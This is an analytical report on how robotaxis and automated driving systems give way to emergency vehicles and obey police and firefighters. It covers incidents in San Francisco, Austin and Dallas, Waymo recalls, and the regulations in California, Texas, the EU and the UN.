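Using both microphones and cameras makes sense because they fail in different conditions. John and Dabaja (2026), in *Multimodal Emergency Vehicle Classification via Audio-Visual Transformers and Knowledge Distillation*, built a model that matches each second of sound to the video frame from the same second, and keeps working if either is missing. It sorted 281 short clips into ambulances, fire engines, police cars and ordinary road scenes with 66.6% accuracy, about 10 points better than with sound alone and 15 points better than with video alone. This low overall score combines errors that differ in importance. Mistaking an ambulance for a police car does little harm, because a driverless vehicle should make way for both, but mistaking it for an ordinary road scene is serious.

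*Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes an experiment in which an emergency vehicle continuously transmitted a radio signal during its run. When the vehicle came within range of a sensor on a traffic light, the light facing it turned green and the others turned red. The paper concludes that future autonomous vehicles won't need special perception software to recognise emergency vehicles.

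That seems too optimistic, because an ambulance from the next county may have no transmitter, and a transmitter can break. Still, short-range vehicle radio typically reaches a few hundred metres in the open, and 300 metres gives 18 seconds' warning at 60 km/h. A message could also include the ambulance's route, which no microphone or camera can detect, so the vehicle could determine whether it is in the way.

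### Choosing where to go

Without that message, the vehicle has to infer where the ambulance is going, and a mistake can make stopping look safer than it is. Suppose a robotaxi is first in a single-lane queue at a junction when it detects a siren. If the ambulance is behind, the robotaxi should edge forward and to the side to let it through. If the ambulance is about to cross the junction, the robotaxi should stay put. Say that staying put delays an ambulance behind by 20 seconds. Edging forward in front of a crossing ambulance carries a 1% chance of a crash, which we count as being as bad as an hour's delay, so its average cost is 36 seconds. (All these numbers are invented.) Edging forward is better only if the chance that the ambulance is behind is above

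36 / (20 + 36) = 64%.

An ADS that can only roughly estimate the ambulance's direction will often fall short of 64%, stay where it is, and block the ambulance. Staying put is reasonable given what it can detect. Better direction-finding should therefore reduce the number of blocked ambulances, while a more cautious setting would increase it.

The harm a stopped vehicle does also depends on its position. On a street with 6 metres of clear width, a car 2 metres wide stopped at the kerb leaves 4 metres, enough for an ambulance to pass. If the same car stops halfway through a U-turn, its length of about 4.8 metres lies across the street and leaves about 1.2 metres, which is too narrow for an ambulance. The standard response to uncertainty, a minimal risk manoeuvre, protects the people in and around the vehicle from a crash, but it may do nothing for a patient waiting for the ambulance.

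A test question in *DriveCombo* shows how hard it is to write a rule for giving way. The model has to infer an emergency vehicle from a siren and red-and-blue lights. The correct answer is to slow down and pull over, and the wrong answers include speeding up to get out of the way and waiting until the ambulance is within 5 metres. Pulling over is right on most streets. But in a narrow underpass with no kerb, the only way to clear the path is to drive on to the exit, and a vehicle that had learned to pull over would stop and block the ambulance.

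An emergency vehicle with its lights on may not be trying to pass. A fire engine may need to turn into a driveway beside the spot where the robotaxi has just parked. The police may be signalling the robotaxi itself to stop, which is a matter of obeying an officer rather than giving way. An ambulance may be parked at the roadside with its lights flashing, and a robotaxi that waited for it to pass would wait indefinitely.

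After giving way, the vehicle has to decide when to set off again. The siren detection system described by Banchero and colleagues analyses four seconds of sound at a time, so it can keep reporting a siren for a few seconds after the sound has ended. This delay is harmless, because emergency vehicles often travel in groups and a short wait helps the vehicle give way to the next one. A siren that stops suddenly is harder to interpret. Crews switch the siren off when they arrive, so a fire engine may have just parked round the corner, with people climbing out of it.

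### How vehicle rules express the duty

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lists emergency vehicles among the things an ADS must detect and respond to. The list does not specify a distance or a manoeuvre, so the manufacturer has to propose both and persuade the approval authority to accept them.

In September 2020, after France asked for an interpretation of Regulation No. 157, the UN's rule for lane-keeping systems, the UN working party on automated vehicles agreed that these systems should "in principle" detect approaching emergency vehicles as traffic rules require, according to GlobalAutoRegs, but said it still needed a definition of an approaching emergency vehicle. The regulation also gives such an approach as an example of an unplanned event that calls for a transition demand, in which the car asks the driver to take over. The ambulance may reach the car before the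 driver does so. If it gains on the car at 50 km/h and is detected at 100 metres, it arrives in about seven seconds, while the driver may take ten before the car begins to stop by itself.

A proposal for the guidance that will accompany the new UN rules on automated driving would rule out relying on remote staff to respond to emergency vehicles. Some manufacturers might prefer that approach because a robotaxi has no driver to hand over to. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposal would make the automated driving system always responsible for detecting and responding to priority vehicles, and would delete examples of other strategies that involved remote intervention.

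The delay in getting a remote answer supports the proposal. If the ADS detects a siren at 100 metres and a remote assistant takes five seconds to look and answer, an ambulance at 60 km/h is 17 metres away when the answer arrives. The proposal, as summarised, would stop manufacturers from relying on remote staff to recognise emergency vehicles, but would still let those staff help a vehicle that is already stuck.

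The proposal has not been settled. In September 2026 the working party sent the World Forum a revised draft of the whole guidance document, for discussion in November and possible adoption in March 2027, according to the session report attached to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). It is unclear whether that draft includes the change on priority vehicles. Even if it does, the change will only be guidance on how to interpret the rules.

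### San Francisco, Austin and Dallas

San Francisco had the first long record of robotaxis obstructing emergency crews. By early August 2023, its Fire Department had logged about 55 incidents that year, including robotaxis driving into closed-off scenes and stopping in front of fire engines. The department's chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said the vehicles were not ready for prime time. Land Line's *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting* reports that the safety campaigner Cathy Chase cited the city's experience to Congress that year as the biggest example available and said it was "not going so well".

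On 14 August 2023, an ambulance crew was trying to leave a San Francisco street with a badly injured pedestrian, who later died. The Fire Department reported that two stationary Cruise robotaxis had delayed the ambulance. Cruise replied that one car had moved off promptly and that the other had stopped to yield, leaving a clear lane that other vehicles used. Both accounts could be partly true, because a car can stop to give way and leave a lane open but still be in the crew's way.

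Three days later a Cruise robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and collided with a fire engine on a call, injuring the robotaxi's passenger. Cruise said the car had detected the siren, but that the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get round traffic and buildings hid it until late. The car braked too late to avoid the engine. If Cruise's account is right, the first step worked and the third failed, because the ADS didn't predict that the engine would come from the wrong side of the road. California's regulators had Cruise halve its fleet while they investigated.

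Waymo's best-known case came on 1 March 2026, after a gunman opened fire outside a bar in Austin. A robotaxi on its way to pick up a rider near the scene stopped sideways across the road while an ambulance was trying to get by. According to Dallas Express, Waymo told reporters that the car had found the road blocked and begun a U-turn, and that another ambulance appeared while it was turning. The car then seems to have yielded by stopping. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes nearly two minutes of video in which a woman pleads with the car to go. Natario (2026) reported in *Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* that the car blocked the road for more than a minute and the ambulance turned round. A police officer eventually drove the car away.

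The harm was probably small. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* reported that the first responders had reached the scene within 57 seconds of the call, and that the head of the county's ambulance service said he didn't believe the blockage had affected any patient. The outcome was partly luck, since each minute's delay in defibrillation after a cardiac arrest lowers the chance of survival by something like 7 to 10%.

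Much less is known about the standoff of 14 September 2026, also in Austin. According to a short item on AutoSpies, an empty Waymo was in the way of a fire engine that was trying to turn into a hotel driveway with its lights flashing, and a guest named David Munoz filmed it. We can't tell from one video clip whether the ADS failed to detect the engine or detected it and misjudged where it was going. The second explanation is at least credible, because pulling to the side and waiting may not help when a fire engine is turning off the road.

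Body-camera footage in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) shows that a deputy constable in Dallas had to drive away an empty Waymo that was blocking crews on their way to a fatal gas explosion.

All three of the Texas vehicles were apparently empty, so giving people on board more authority would not have helped. The EU's rules, for example, let an on-board operator ask a stopped vehicle to creep out of the way, which would move it 10 metres in six seconds. Robotaxis spend part of every day driving empty to their next passenger. When an empty vehicle is in the way, the options are a better ADS, faster remote help and a way for the crew outside to move it.

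### The letter of 8 July 2026

By the summer, complaints had reached the federal regulator, NHTSA. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless systems describing "a clear pattern" of vehicles interfering with police and other first responders over the previous several months (NHTSA, 2026). The agency had documented multiple cases of vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, or failing to respond to signs such as flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

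The word "insufficiency" matters because it means a missing ability, which a company has to build before the vehicle is fit for the street. If a company can instead treat a blocked ambulance as a freak event, it can fix each case after it happens. NHTSA reminded developers that it can use its enforcement powers against those that don't deal with significant safety problems.

The letter gave no counts, named no companies or specific incidents, and set no standard. NHTSA told developers to bring solutions to meetings that it would schedule by the end of July. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) interpreted the letter as aimed at Waymo, which then ran driverless vehicles in 11 American cities.

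The companies' proposals at those meetings do not appear to be public. On 30 July NHTSA announced a package of measures that mostly favoured the industry, including permission for Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year. The package also included the planned update of the voluntary guidance, which is to cover emergency responders, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A $5 million partnership with a body linked to SAE is meant to gather data for the first performance standards. City transport officials sent in their own recommendations in September, and NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) mentions first responders in its title. So far the letter has led to consultation but no new federal duty for any developer.

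*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a bill from Representative Kevin Mullin that would require companies to run an emergency hotline with a 30-second response and would give NHTSA two years to set minimum standards for how vehicles support responders. Those standards could cover giving way, whereas the hotline would help only after a vehicle had failed to give way. In Texas, new rules require emergency response plans from robotaxi companies, according to *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026).

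California's governor signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September 2026, and most of it takes effect in July 2028, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Companies will have to provide "local incident technicians" who can come to the scene, and to report more about their response times. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* reports that local authorities will be able to penalise a company whose vehicle blocks first responders for more than 30 minutes. That threshold suits a disabled vehicle that needs towing. Waymo would have faced no penalty under a rule like this for the car in Austin, which blocked the road for a minute or two.

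### What the counts leave out

After the March shooting, Waymo gave Austin and Texas officials a confidential account of the event and promised to improve its emergency response procedures, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). It has also developed an online course for first responders, described by FireRescue1. Training helps crews deal with a stuck vehicle, but it also gives them one more job. Morrison made the same objection in July, saying that crews don't bring spare people to an emergency to move cars, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported.

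An independent evaluation also found that Waymo's vehicles could detect emergency vehicles and respond to hand signals, as Hawkins (2024) reported in *Waymo’s robotaxis pass the first responder test*. This is decent evidence that the detection works. At the Austin shooting 15 months later, the car apparently noticed the ambulance but then responded poorly.

A comparison with human drivers would be more useful than any of this, but there doesn't seem to be a good one. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. That figure doesn't include ambulances stuck behind stationary robotaxis, because those aren't crashes. Human drivers block ambulances too, because they panic, have loud music on or can't see a gap, but hardly anyone films them doing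 it.

Raw counts of robotaxi incidents don't show how often the cars fail to give way to emergency vehicles. Austin had documented 230 issues with self-driving cars by March 2026, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know how many of those issues involved emergency vehicles and how often the cars met one. Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week early in 2026. If one ride in 50 met an emergency vehicle on a call, there would be 8,000 encounters a week, and one blocked ambulance a week would be a failure rate of 1 in 8,000, which might well be better than that of human drivers. If only one ride in 5,000 did, the same blocked ambulance would mean a failure rate of 1 in 80, which would be dreadful.

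Fleet growth also makes the trend harder to interpret. Robotaxi fleets more than doubled in 2025, so complaints could have doubled without the vehicles getting any worse. A fire chief may reasonably reply that the number of blocked fire engines matters to the people waiting for them, whatever the size of the fleet.

The length of each delay matters as much as the number of delays. Suppose human drivers get in the way in 1 encounter in 500, for five seconds, until someone shouts at them, and robotaxis in 1 in 8,000, but for two minutes. (These numbers are invented too.) The average delay per encounter is 0.010 seconds for the humans and 0.015 for the robotaxis, so the robotaxis delay ambulances more on average, even though they get in the way one-sixteenth as often.

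To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles block fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the emergency vehicles they meet, a company would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. At 8,000 encounters a week, that would take only about four weeks. The company's own logs wouldn't be enough, because an ADS that failed to detect an ambulance wouldn't record the encounter. Somebody would have to match the robotaxis' positions against the dispatch records of ambulances and fire engines.

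## Obeying police officers and firefighters

Every driver near a siren must make room, but a police officer or firefighter may want one particular vehicle to stop, turn round or drive through a red light. The officer can signal by hand, lay a line of flares, make a traffic stop, talk to the company's staff, send an electronic message, or get in and drive. The quickest methods depend on the ADS understanding what somebody on the street wants, and the most reliable can take minutes.

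California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules on 28 April 2026 that cover most of these methods. Four parts of California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* took effect on 1 July 2026:

- Staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, by phone or through the vehicle.
- If the vehicle has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it to stop or move the vehicle in an emergency.
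- The company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message.
- Police may issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless vehicle appears to break a traffic law.

The first three apply to vehicles under 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) that need no human driver, so they cover robotaxis but not heavy trucks.

### Hand signals

To obey a hand signal, the ADS has to pick out the person giving it, decide whether that person may direct traffic, and work out what the gesture means and which vehicle it is for. It then has to keep obeying until the person gives a different signal.

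Gesture-recognition software usually tracks the shoulders, elbows and wrists over a second or two, because a raised arm in a single image could be the start of "stop" or the middle of "come on". Researchers have little public footage to train it on. One 2020 collection, TCG, contains 250 recordings of actors making traffic-control gestures. Each lasts 16 to 90 seconds, for a total of at most about six hours. Software tested on recordings like these typically identifies about nine in ten gestures correctly, though actors probably signal more clearly than a tired officer in the rain.

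Robotaxi companies have far more footage of their own, and an independent evaluation reported by Hawkins in 2024 found that Waymo's vehicles could respond to hand signals. But a vehicle can recognise a signal and still fail to obey it. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese newspaper's account of Waymo's recall filing, describes a crash in May 2026 at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo recognised the signal to stop and halted before the line, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the Waymo set off without a signal to go and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction.

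Waymo found no other crash with this cause. It finished updating the software on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

This vehicle recognised the gesture but failed to retain the order, so a test that scored the software on separate clips would have marked it correct. In an invented example, an officer directs a junction for ten minutes and changes which road may go every 30 seconds. If a bus hides the officer for five seconds, there is less than a 1% chance that the officer leaves in that time and about a 17% chance that the signal changes. The order to stop is therefore probably still in force, and if it isn't, waiting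 for a new signal only annoys the drivers behind. A vehicle that has seen nobody for several minutes should ask remote staff, because it could otherwise wait at an empty junction indefinitely.

Anyone can raise a hand, so the ADS also needs evidence that the person has authority. This evidence can include a uniform, a reflective vest, a nearby patrol car or other drivers obeying the person. As with passengers' orders, the vehicle needs much less evidence for "stop" than for "go", because obeying a prankster's signal to drive through a red light could kill somebody.

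### Flares, cones and rolling roadblocks

Officers also direct traffic with objects, such as flares, cones, tape or a patrol car parked across a lane. The vehicle then has to infer an order from their arrangement. For example, a gap between two cones may be closed to traffic even if it is wide enough to drive through.

The order is even harder to infer when the roadblock is moving. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were running a traffic break on northbound Interstate 280 in San Francisco, slowing traffic and keeping it behind their patrol cars so that they could clear debris. A driverless Waymo tried to get past. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the Waymo edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates, and a cruiser swerves into the gap.

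CHP confirmed that several officers had used their cars to block the Waymo, which "ultimately complied" and stayed back with the other traffic, according to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*. "Complied" seems too strong a word, since the officers' cars left the Waymo little choice. CHP had not communicated with Waymo about the incident, and it was unclear whether anyone was on board.

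The mistake is easy to understand, because ordinary traffic rules let a car overtake a slower one when the road beside it is free. A human driver who sees patrol cars spread across the lanes realises that the police don't want anyone to pass, even if no sign forbids it. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that police sometimes need drivers to ignore posted rules and follow an officer's instructions.

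Waymo's vehicles also had trouble with stationary closures. Tiền Phong counts 11 cases in which they entered closed freeway lanes. In eight, between 1 October and 6 November, the vehicles failed to recognise closures that crews had marked with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Waymo restricted where its system could drive on 6 November, but three more vehicles entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November. None of the 11 cases caused a crash or an injury. We can't calculate a failure rate because we don't know how many closures the vehicles handled correctly, but the last three cases are good evidence that the first restriction wasn't enough.

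A minimal risk manoeuvre offers no protection here, because a closure that the ADS doesn't recognise won't trigger one. Waymo acknowledged in its filing that a vehicle could continue at high speed after entering a closed lane.

On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymos from California's freeways. It mentioned the traffic break, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, but it found an "imminent hazard" because vehicles had repeatedly driven into construction zones. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reported that one of those incidents involved three Waymos on 5 November, the day before the traffic break. The ban stays until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other cities.

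Mistakes at closures around a crime scene can be more dangerous. In December 2025, a Waymo in Los Angeles drove through a standoff in which police were holding a suspect at gunpoint.

Traffic cones make it easy to fake a road closure. In 2023 activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting cones on their bonnets. A vehicle can't check who placed a cone, but it rarely needs to, because going round a fake closure adds only a few minutes to the trip. It should treat a closure as real until a person with authority tells it otherwise.

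### Traffic stops

Flashing lights behind a vehicle can mean "let me pass" or "pull over", and moving to the side and stopping is usually right in both cases. The vehicle may then leave if the patrol car goes by, but it has to stay if the patrol car parks behind it.

In April 2022, San Francisco police stopped an empty Cruise robotaxi that was driving at night without headlights. After an officer walked up to it, the car drove off and stopped again further along the street. Cruise said the car had moved to a safer place. A human driver who did the same would probably have seemed to be fleeing. For heavy trucks, California now requires companies to certify that remote staff will obey an officer's commands during a stop and won't move the vehicle unless an officer directs them to. The ADS should also keep the vehicle stopped until an officer directs it to move.

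A vehicle may also fail to stop for police. In May 2026, Elliot Slade and his fiancée were in a Waymo that drove through a freeway construction zone with police chasing it, according to CBS News' *San Francisco man recalls being inside Waymo*. Slade said it sped up for about 20 seconds, reaching 70 mph (113 km/h), and that nobody answered their call. It eventually left the freeway and pulled over in a residential area, where a Waymo employee came on the line. We have only the passengers' account of what happened inside, but if it is right, neither they nor the police could stop the vehicle when both wanted it to stop.

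Until recently, California police who stopped a driverless vehicle had nobody to ticket. When officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they could only report it to the company. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance for an alleged traffic violation. The notice records the alleged violation, its time and place, the licence plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving seemed dangerous.

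California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the change as a power to "cite" companies. Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice carries no fine under the clause that creates it. Its force comes from the measures the DMV may take next, such as demanding sensor data, shrinking the company's fleet or suspending its permit. For a company with thousands of vehicles, these could matter much more than a fine of a few hundred dollars.

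An officer can issue a notice without stopping the vehicle by sending copies to the DMV and the company within 72 hours of the incident. This is usually the better choice for a minor violation by an occupied robotaxi, because the passenger did nothing wrong and a roadside stop creates a new hazard. Potter found no report of a citation over the traffic break, although officers had been able to issue notices for four months.

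### Speaking to staff through the vehicle

If the automated driving system (ADS) doesn't follow an officer's instructions, the officer can talk to a person who may be able to direct it. California requires both a dedicated phone line and a two-way voice device on the vehicle.

The 30-second limit covers only the time it takes to reach someone. If staff answer after 30 seconds, take 20 to understand the problem and 10 to send an instruction, and the vehicle takes 15 to move, an ambulance has waited 75 seconds. The 20, 10 and 15 are invented figures, but the total is within the range of the delay in Austin in March, so a company could obey the rule and still cause a similar delay.

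The wording is also loose about what staff must be able to do. Companies have to certify that they have staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs. Because the list is joined by "or", the ability to immobilise the vehicle might be enough. That would help when a robotaxi is driving towards a fire hose, but not when an ambulance is stuck behind one that has already stopped. The DMV should require at least one way of moving the vehicle.

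The most likely failures are that the officer doesn't know where the vehicle's speaker is or can't hear it over a fire engine, or that many vehicles call for help at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. Staff can fairly easily question an impostor at the kerb because cameras can show them whether there is a uniform and a patrol car, but a caller on the phone is harder to check. Companies have to publish the dedicated number in a First Responder Interaction Plan, so anybody can ring it and claim to be a fire captain. Staff can call the local dispatch centre back on a number they already hold, but this takes up time that the 30-second rule was meant to save.

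### Electronic orders to clear an area

Dealing with robotaxis one at a time makes little sense at a large fire or a shooting. California lets dispatchers, first responders and other peace officers send an emergency geofencing message directing vehicles to leave or avoid a place, which is identified by address, junction or coordinates. The company must issue that direction to its fleet within two minutes and keep it in force for as long as the official specifies.

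According to the DMV's announcement, any driverless vehicle already inside the zone "must exit" and no others may enter. The regulation requires the company to send an instruction within two minutes, but meeting that deadline does not mean every vehicle has left.

Suppose a fire captain closes an area 1 km across, and a robotaxi company has two minutes to pass the message to its vehicles. A robotaxi outside the area, driving at 30 km/h, covers 1 km in that time, so it could reach the middle before the company has to tell it anything. Driving the 500 metres out at 15 km/h would take another two minutes. The vehicle could therefore be in the area until four minutes after the message, even though the company met its deadline. It might stay much longer if it had lost its data connection or a fire engine had boxed it in.

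The narrower duty is still defensible, because a company controls when it sends an instruction but not whether the street is clear. A strict duty to leave within two minutes might make vehicles drive over hoses or through a crowd running the other way. But the captain needs to know what is in the street, so a reply listing the vehicles still there, with their positions and whether anyone is on board, would be more useful than an assurance that the company has sent the message.

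The rules allow officials to use "commonly available communication methods", which makes the system easy for a small fire department to adopt but also easier for others to imitate. An agency that wants to send messages must notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply everything the agency needs. That would be a good time to exchange passwords or digital keys, though the clause doesn't require them. Companies must separately certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against false control commands.

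A false message that sends robotaxis away from a street usually does little harm, though a burglar could use one to get their cameras out of the way. The company should therefore obey such a message immediately and check the sender while the vehicles are leaving. It should check the sender before obeying a message that would bring vehicles into an area or stop them where they are.

### Getting in to drive

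As a last resort, an officer can drive the vehicle away if the door is unlocked, the controls work and there is a reliable way to confirm that the ADS has disengaged. A Zoox robotaxi has no steering wheel, so an emergency crew would need the company or a tow truck to move it.

Every First Responder Interaction Plan in California must explain how to approach the vehicle safely, tell whether it is driving itself, switch that mode off and confirm that it is off. It must also cover cutting the electrical power, removing the vehicle from the road, finding out whether passengers are inside and helping them out. Companies must review the plan at least once a year, and must train first responders who work where the vehicles run. A plan is only useful if responders remember it during an emergency, which is a good argument for making every company's vehicles work the same way.

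The DMV's announcement lists "access to manual vehicle override systems" as a requirement. But the regulation requires this access only "if" the vehicle has such a system, and only for police and firefighters. The clause omits ambulance crews, who count as first responders elsewhere in the rules and may be the first to find a robotaxi in their way.

A vehicle that is easy for an officer to drive may also be easy to steal. In 2025, police in Los Angeles arrested a man who had allegedly tried to get behind the wheel of a Waymo and drive off. A secret code shared by all officers would soon leak. If 10,000 officers knew it and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it in a year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 63%. To avoid this, remote staff could instead unlock the controls after looking at the officer on camera, but that wouldn't work if the data link failed. A single-use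 code from the police dispatcher would be a sensible backup.

### The Austin shooting of 1 March 2026

Several of these methods were tested in about two minutes when a driverless car blocked an ambulance in Austin. Police received a call at around 1.40 am about a man shooting at a bar on West Sixth Street. The gunman killed two people and wounded 14 before officers shot him dead, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*. At about 2 am, Matthew Turnage was leaving a nearby club and had ordered a ride through Uber, which sent a Waymo. Turnage filmed the car moving and stopping several times in front of the ambulance while bystanders shouted at the car.

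Waymo said that during its U-turn the car "briefly yielded and was assisted by a nearby officer". The word "assisted" leaves open who moved the car, and news reports disagree:

| Source | How the car moved |
|---|---|
| FOX 7 Austin | An officer got in to help move it |
| CBS News | An officer appeared to talk to the company through the car's external speaker, then got in and drove it away |
| Fox News | An officer got in and drove it into a nearby garage |
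| The Daily Dot | An officer talked to the company through the car's speakers and got them to move it to a garage |

The first three accounts are consistent, and Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting* includes a picture of the officer opening the driver's door. The Daily Dot's *Next level dystopian* differs. Most likely the officer spoke to the company first and then drove, and the Daily Dot merged the two steps. If so, talking to staff did not clear the road by itself, although it may have let the officer take the controls.

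California requires driverless vehicle companies to report, for each immobilised vehicle, how many minutes it stood still, whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle, and whether a first responder drove it, a remote assistant's command moved it or it was towed.

Robert Luckritz, who heads the Austin-Travis County emergency medical service, didn't believe the blockage had affected any patient's outcome, and noted that more than 20 units and other resources had responded. Christa Stedman, a spokesperson for the service, said the officer had followed "established protocol". Land Line reported that Cooper Lohr of Consumer Reports called the blockage an "unacceptable operational failure". Both views are reasonable, because this response had enough ambulances to manage with one delayed for a minute or two, but a call with only one ambulance would not have had that margin.

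A geofencing message might have prevented all of this. The car arrived about 20 minutes after the first call, so if a dispatcher had closed the block within ten minutes, there would have been plenty of time to move the pickup elsewhere. Geofencing would probably have been the most useful of the methods that night because it doesn't require the vehicle to interpret the scene.

### Texas's rules

Texas's 2026 rules require emergency response plans, licensing and stronger oversight for robotaxi fleets, according to EMS1. The rules follow a 2025 state law, Senate Bill 2807, which requires companies to get state authorisation to run driverless vehicles commercially. Companies must also tell first responders how to reach their staff, how to recognise whether a vehicle is driving itself and how to get it off the road.

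Texas's approach resembles California's requirement for an interaction plan, but California also sets deadlines of 30 seconds and two minutes, which make it much easier to prove that a company was too slow. A plan that promises a "prompt" answer can inform officers, but a regulator would struggle to enforce that promise. Relying on plans does allow flexibility, which is useful because a truck on an empty West Texas highway and a robotaxi outside an Austin bar need different arrangements. Texas could keep that flexibility by letting each company propose its own deadlines and then holding the company to them.

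### Impostors

Impersonators can easily buy police lights and uniforms. In June 2025, a gunman dressed as a police officer, whose vehicle had police-style lights, killed a Minnesota legislator and her husband at their home. A human driver who doubts that a traffic stop is genuine can slow down, switch on the hazard lights, call the emergency number and drive to a well-lit place. A robotaxi passenger can make the call but can't choose where the vehicle stops.

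The vehicle can reduce the danger by treating stopping and opening its doors as separate steps. It should pull over for anything that looks like a police car, preferably somewhere lit, and keep the doors locked from the outside while staff ask the police dispatcher whether an officer is there. The passenger should still be able to get out and should be told what is happening.

This check takes officers' time. If one stop in 10,000 is by an impostor and each check takes a minute (both numbers are invented), officers spend about 167 hours waiting for each impostor that staff catch. That seems too much for empty vehicles, where the worst outcome is a theft. The delay is easier to justify when a passenger is alone at night, and staff could finish much of the check while the officer walks up to the car. A firefighter who can see smoke in the cabin shouldn't have to wait at all.

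In California, an officer who stops a driverless vehicle to issue a notice must state their name and department. The DMV can also ask the company for audio and video of the whole encounter. Neither rule would stop a determined impostor, but staff can check the name, and the recording could deter impostors who know about the cameras.

### Passengers' rights during a stop

American law already protects passengers in ordinary traffic stops. The Supreme Court held in *Brendlin v. California* (2007) that police who stop a car also seize its passengers, who can therefore challenge the stop in court. *Maryland v. Wilson* (1997) still allows officers to order passengers out of the car. *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015) bars officers from prolonging a stop beyond the time needed to deal with the violation unless they have reasonable suspicion of another offense.

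These rulings suggest that police stops of robotaxis should be short. If the ADS ran a red light, the matter is between the officer and the company. Once the notice is in the compartment with the registration papers, the officer has little left to do, and the passenger should be free to continue the trip or walk away. Courts will have to work out the details, because the judges in those cases assumed that somebody in the car was driving.

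The company operating a driverless car can also start a stop. *Waymo pulls over, calls cops on juvenile riders who had ‘ghost gun’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that on 3 September 2026, Waymo pulled over one of its own cars in San Francisco after detecting what it called a violation of its terms of service involving a firearm. Waymo alerted the emergency services, and officers carried out a "high-risk vehicle stop", detained the two young passengers and found a loaded rifle. In July, Waymo had contacted the police in San Mateo about teenagers who were drinking and shooting toy guns in the back of a car.

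Few people would object to the first call. But the constitutional limits on searches apply to the government, and generally not to a private company that watches its own cabin and decides for itself to call the police. California requires companies either to anonymize any personal information the vehicle collects beyond what safe operation needs, or to tell passengers what that information is and how they will use it. A passenger who reads the disclosure will at least know about the camera. The toy guns show the danger of a mistaken report, because officers who expect a rifle may arrive with their weapons drawn and could shoot a child.

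### Moving an occupied vehicle

An officer may need to move a robotaxi when its passenger wants it to stay. California's clauses on moving a vehicle make no exception for an occupied one. That seems right for a short move to clear a road, since the passenger has no special claim to that piece of street and a taxi driver would have to move even if the customer objected.

An officer who moves an occupied vehicle is also moving a passenger, who may be frightened of the stranger at the door or having a seizure that movement could make worse. The officer should say what is about to happen and let the passenger get out first if it's safe. But if an ambulance is waiting and the passenger uses a wheelchair, it's better to move with them on board and stop at the first clear space. Helping them out might take several minutes, while moving 20 metres at 6 km/h takes 12 seconds.

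The justification for letting a first responder move an occupied vehicle ends once the road is clear. An officer needs the same legal grounds to take a passenger to a police station as to take anyone else, and shouldn't be able to use the power to move a vehicle to detain someone without those grounds. A simple safeguard would be to limit the override to walking pace and a few hundred metres while a passenger is inside, and to require approval from the company's staff for anything beyond that. The limit would need an exception for dangers such as a wildfire or a nearby gunman, when the officer may have to drive the passenger far and fast.

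## Ranking commands that conflict

When a passenger, a remote assistant and a police officer give conflicting commands, the vehicle may have only a second or two to choose. Someone therefore has to write a priority rule beforehand that determines which command prevails.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation contains the beginnings of a ranking. The automated driving system must put protecting human life first, and if it cannot avoid putting one life or another at risk, it may not weigh people by their personal characteristics. The principle is sound, but it doesn't help much when a passenger with chest pain wants to stop in front of an ambulance carrying a patient with the same symptom.

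### Describing a command

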